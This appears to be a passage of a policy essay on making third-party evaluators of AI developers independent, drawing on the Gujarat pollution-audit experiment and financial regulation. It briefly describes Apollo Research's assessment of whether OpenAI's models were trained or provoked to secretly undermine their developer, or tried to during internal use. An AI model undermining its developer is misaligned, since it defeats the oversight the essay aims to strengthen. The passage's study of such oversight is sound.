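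Anthropic has come closer to this than OpenAI. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, the team has six members, and Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask for redactions only within categories defined in advance.

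OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the agreements.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Some information withheld |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
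| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months; conversations mainly with pre-approved staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its staff will work on OpenAI's premises. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the Slack messages OpenAI employees send one another. OpenAI responds that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not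 on the approved list.

The blogger thezvi makes a more basic criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, arguing that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. State laws turn those commitments into legal duties, so the pilot would give a regulator little help in enforcing them. The pilot mostly tests how models behave, which is valuable but often means testing for the absence of a behavior. Three of the four claims that Apollo will examine are of this kind: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, and that they have not tried to do so during internal use.

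Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement or Apollo has independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections have some value because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

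Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

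Redaction involves a trade-off. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for a separate project and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. If he is right, outsiders will often have to trust an evaluator's reading of evidence they cannot see, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator has a reason to please the developer.

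### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when firms can no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment was run with the state's pollution regulator and covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories. Under the existing rules, each plant had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

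The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The typical repeat visit came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

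Under the old system, false reporting was widespread. Auditors reported 7 per cent of readings for particles in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, but 59 per cent of repeat readings were above it. They reported 73 per cent of readings as just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of repeat readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings justified. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

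The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the highest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

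A separate part of the experiment increased official inspections of plants. According to preliminary results in the companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

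The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

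### Applying the results to AI auditors

AI developers now choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did, and sometimes pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture, a very large consulting company, does not depend on Anthropic to survive, but it has commercial reasons to keep a partner happy. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to models and free usage.

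Paying AI evaluators centrally would not be enough to make them independent, because they also need the developer to let them in. METR and Redwood told Reuters that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings, and nobody had paid them to be lenient. Auditors in Gujarat did not face this problem under the new system, because plants could not turn them away. AI auditors would need a similar legal right of entry.

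Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. If there were four qualified evaluators and six developers, a regulator could still assign them at random every two or three years. Developers worried about trade secrets could object to an evaluator that had just evaluated a rival, so the rules would need waiting periods, which would leave even fewer evaluators available.

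Repeat checks suit some parts of an AI audit. If a developer keeps a copy of the tested model and the software around it, a second team can run the same tests months later. If that team repeated a random 20 per cent of the tests, an auditor who had falsified five results would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one being rechecked. Testers would have to record how much effort they made and which supporting software they used. A regulator could also pay auditors for accuracy on these tests, but not for accuracy in judging whether safeguards are sufficient, because nobody has a correct answer to compare that judgement with.

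Honest audits also need consequences. Extra inspections alone achieved little in Gujarat, even though the regulator could shut a plant. If an AI evaluator publishes a critical report under the White House accord, the developer may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty. The European Commission could respond to the same report with an order or a fine.

### Fixed minimum duties that developers can only raise

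A law could combine the two kinds of rule by setting minimum duties for every large developer and letting the developer's own assessment add to them but never reduce them. This works like Basel III's output floor. Suppose full safeguards for a dangerous model cost $100 million a year, and the law requires $60 million worth of them regardless of the developer's assessment. A developer that calls the model safe then saves $40 million instead of $100 million. If the fine is $200 million, the regulator needs a 20 per cent chance of detecting and proving under-reporting to deter it, instead of a 50 per cent chance.

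A legal minimum would also limit how far a developer could cut its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without any. Like other minimums, it would make developers of harmless models pay for precautions they don't need, and developers of the most dangerous models would still gain by understating the danger to avoid precautions beyond the minimum.

The combination also gives a developer a reason not to look for danger if finding it can only increase the developer's duties, as with the bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's example. The minimum should therefore include a fixed amount of testing by outsiders. It could also require developers to keep computing logs, preserve copies of tested models, and give evaluators access to staff and internal messages. These duties do little on their own to make a model safer, but a regulator can check them easily, and they make the detailed standard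 easier to check.

### An industry body with government supervision

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes that developers regulate themselves through a body modelled on FINRA, which polices US brokers under government supervision. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The industry would fund the body, allowing it to offer market salaries, and developers would lend it safety researchers to help write audit rules. The body could require all members to have experts attack a model before release. With common rules, developers would not have to fear losing customers to less careful competitors.

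Such a body could adopt much of the Gujarat system. It could pay auditors from a levy on every developer, so that no developer pays its auditor directly. It could also assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

The main danger is that developers would control the body. The proposal acknowledges this, but points out that every form of regulation faces the same risk and that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. Some designs make control easier, however. If six developers each have a seat, the board needs at least seven independent directors to outvote them. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its income. An AI body with six equal contributors would lose a sixth of its income by expelling one, and the expelled developer might keep operating unless a law made membership compulsory. The government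 agency would therefore need the power to overrule the body and to act against a developer directly.

### Capital held against AI risk

A law could require AI developers to hold capital, as banks do, against the harm their models might cause. If a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion had to hold 20 per cent of that, it would set aside $10 billion. That would cover the damage from a $1 billion cyberattack but only 1 per cent of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and it could not reverse any deaths.

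Capital would still make penalties and liability more credible, because a developer with $10 billion set aside could not claim to be unable to pay. The capital would influence the developer's behaviour only if someone had a legal claim on it after an accident. Banks' losses reduce their capital automatically, whereas most of the harm from an AI system would fall on other people, who would have to win compensation in court.

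Basing the capital requirement on the developer's own estimate of risk would recreate the problem with IRB models in a worse form. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue could hold 5 per cent of it instead of 20 if it judged its models safe. It would hold $7.5 billion less, and if each dollar of capital costs the owners 10 cents a year, it would save $750 million a year. That saving would depend on an estimate of catastrophe risk that regulators might be unable to check against outcomes for decades. A flat share of revenue would remove the incentive to underestimate risk, but it would give safer developers no discount. Regulators could offer a discount for things they can verify, such as passing tests run by an independently chosen auditor and repeated by a second team.
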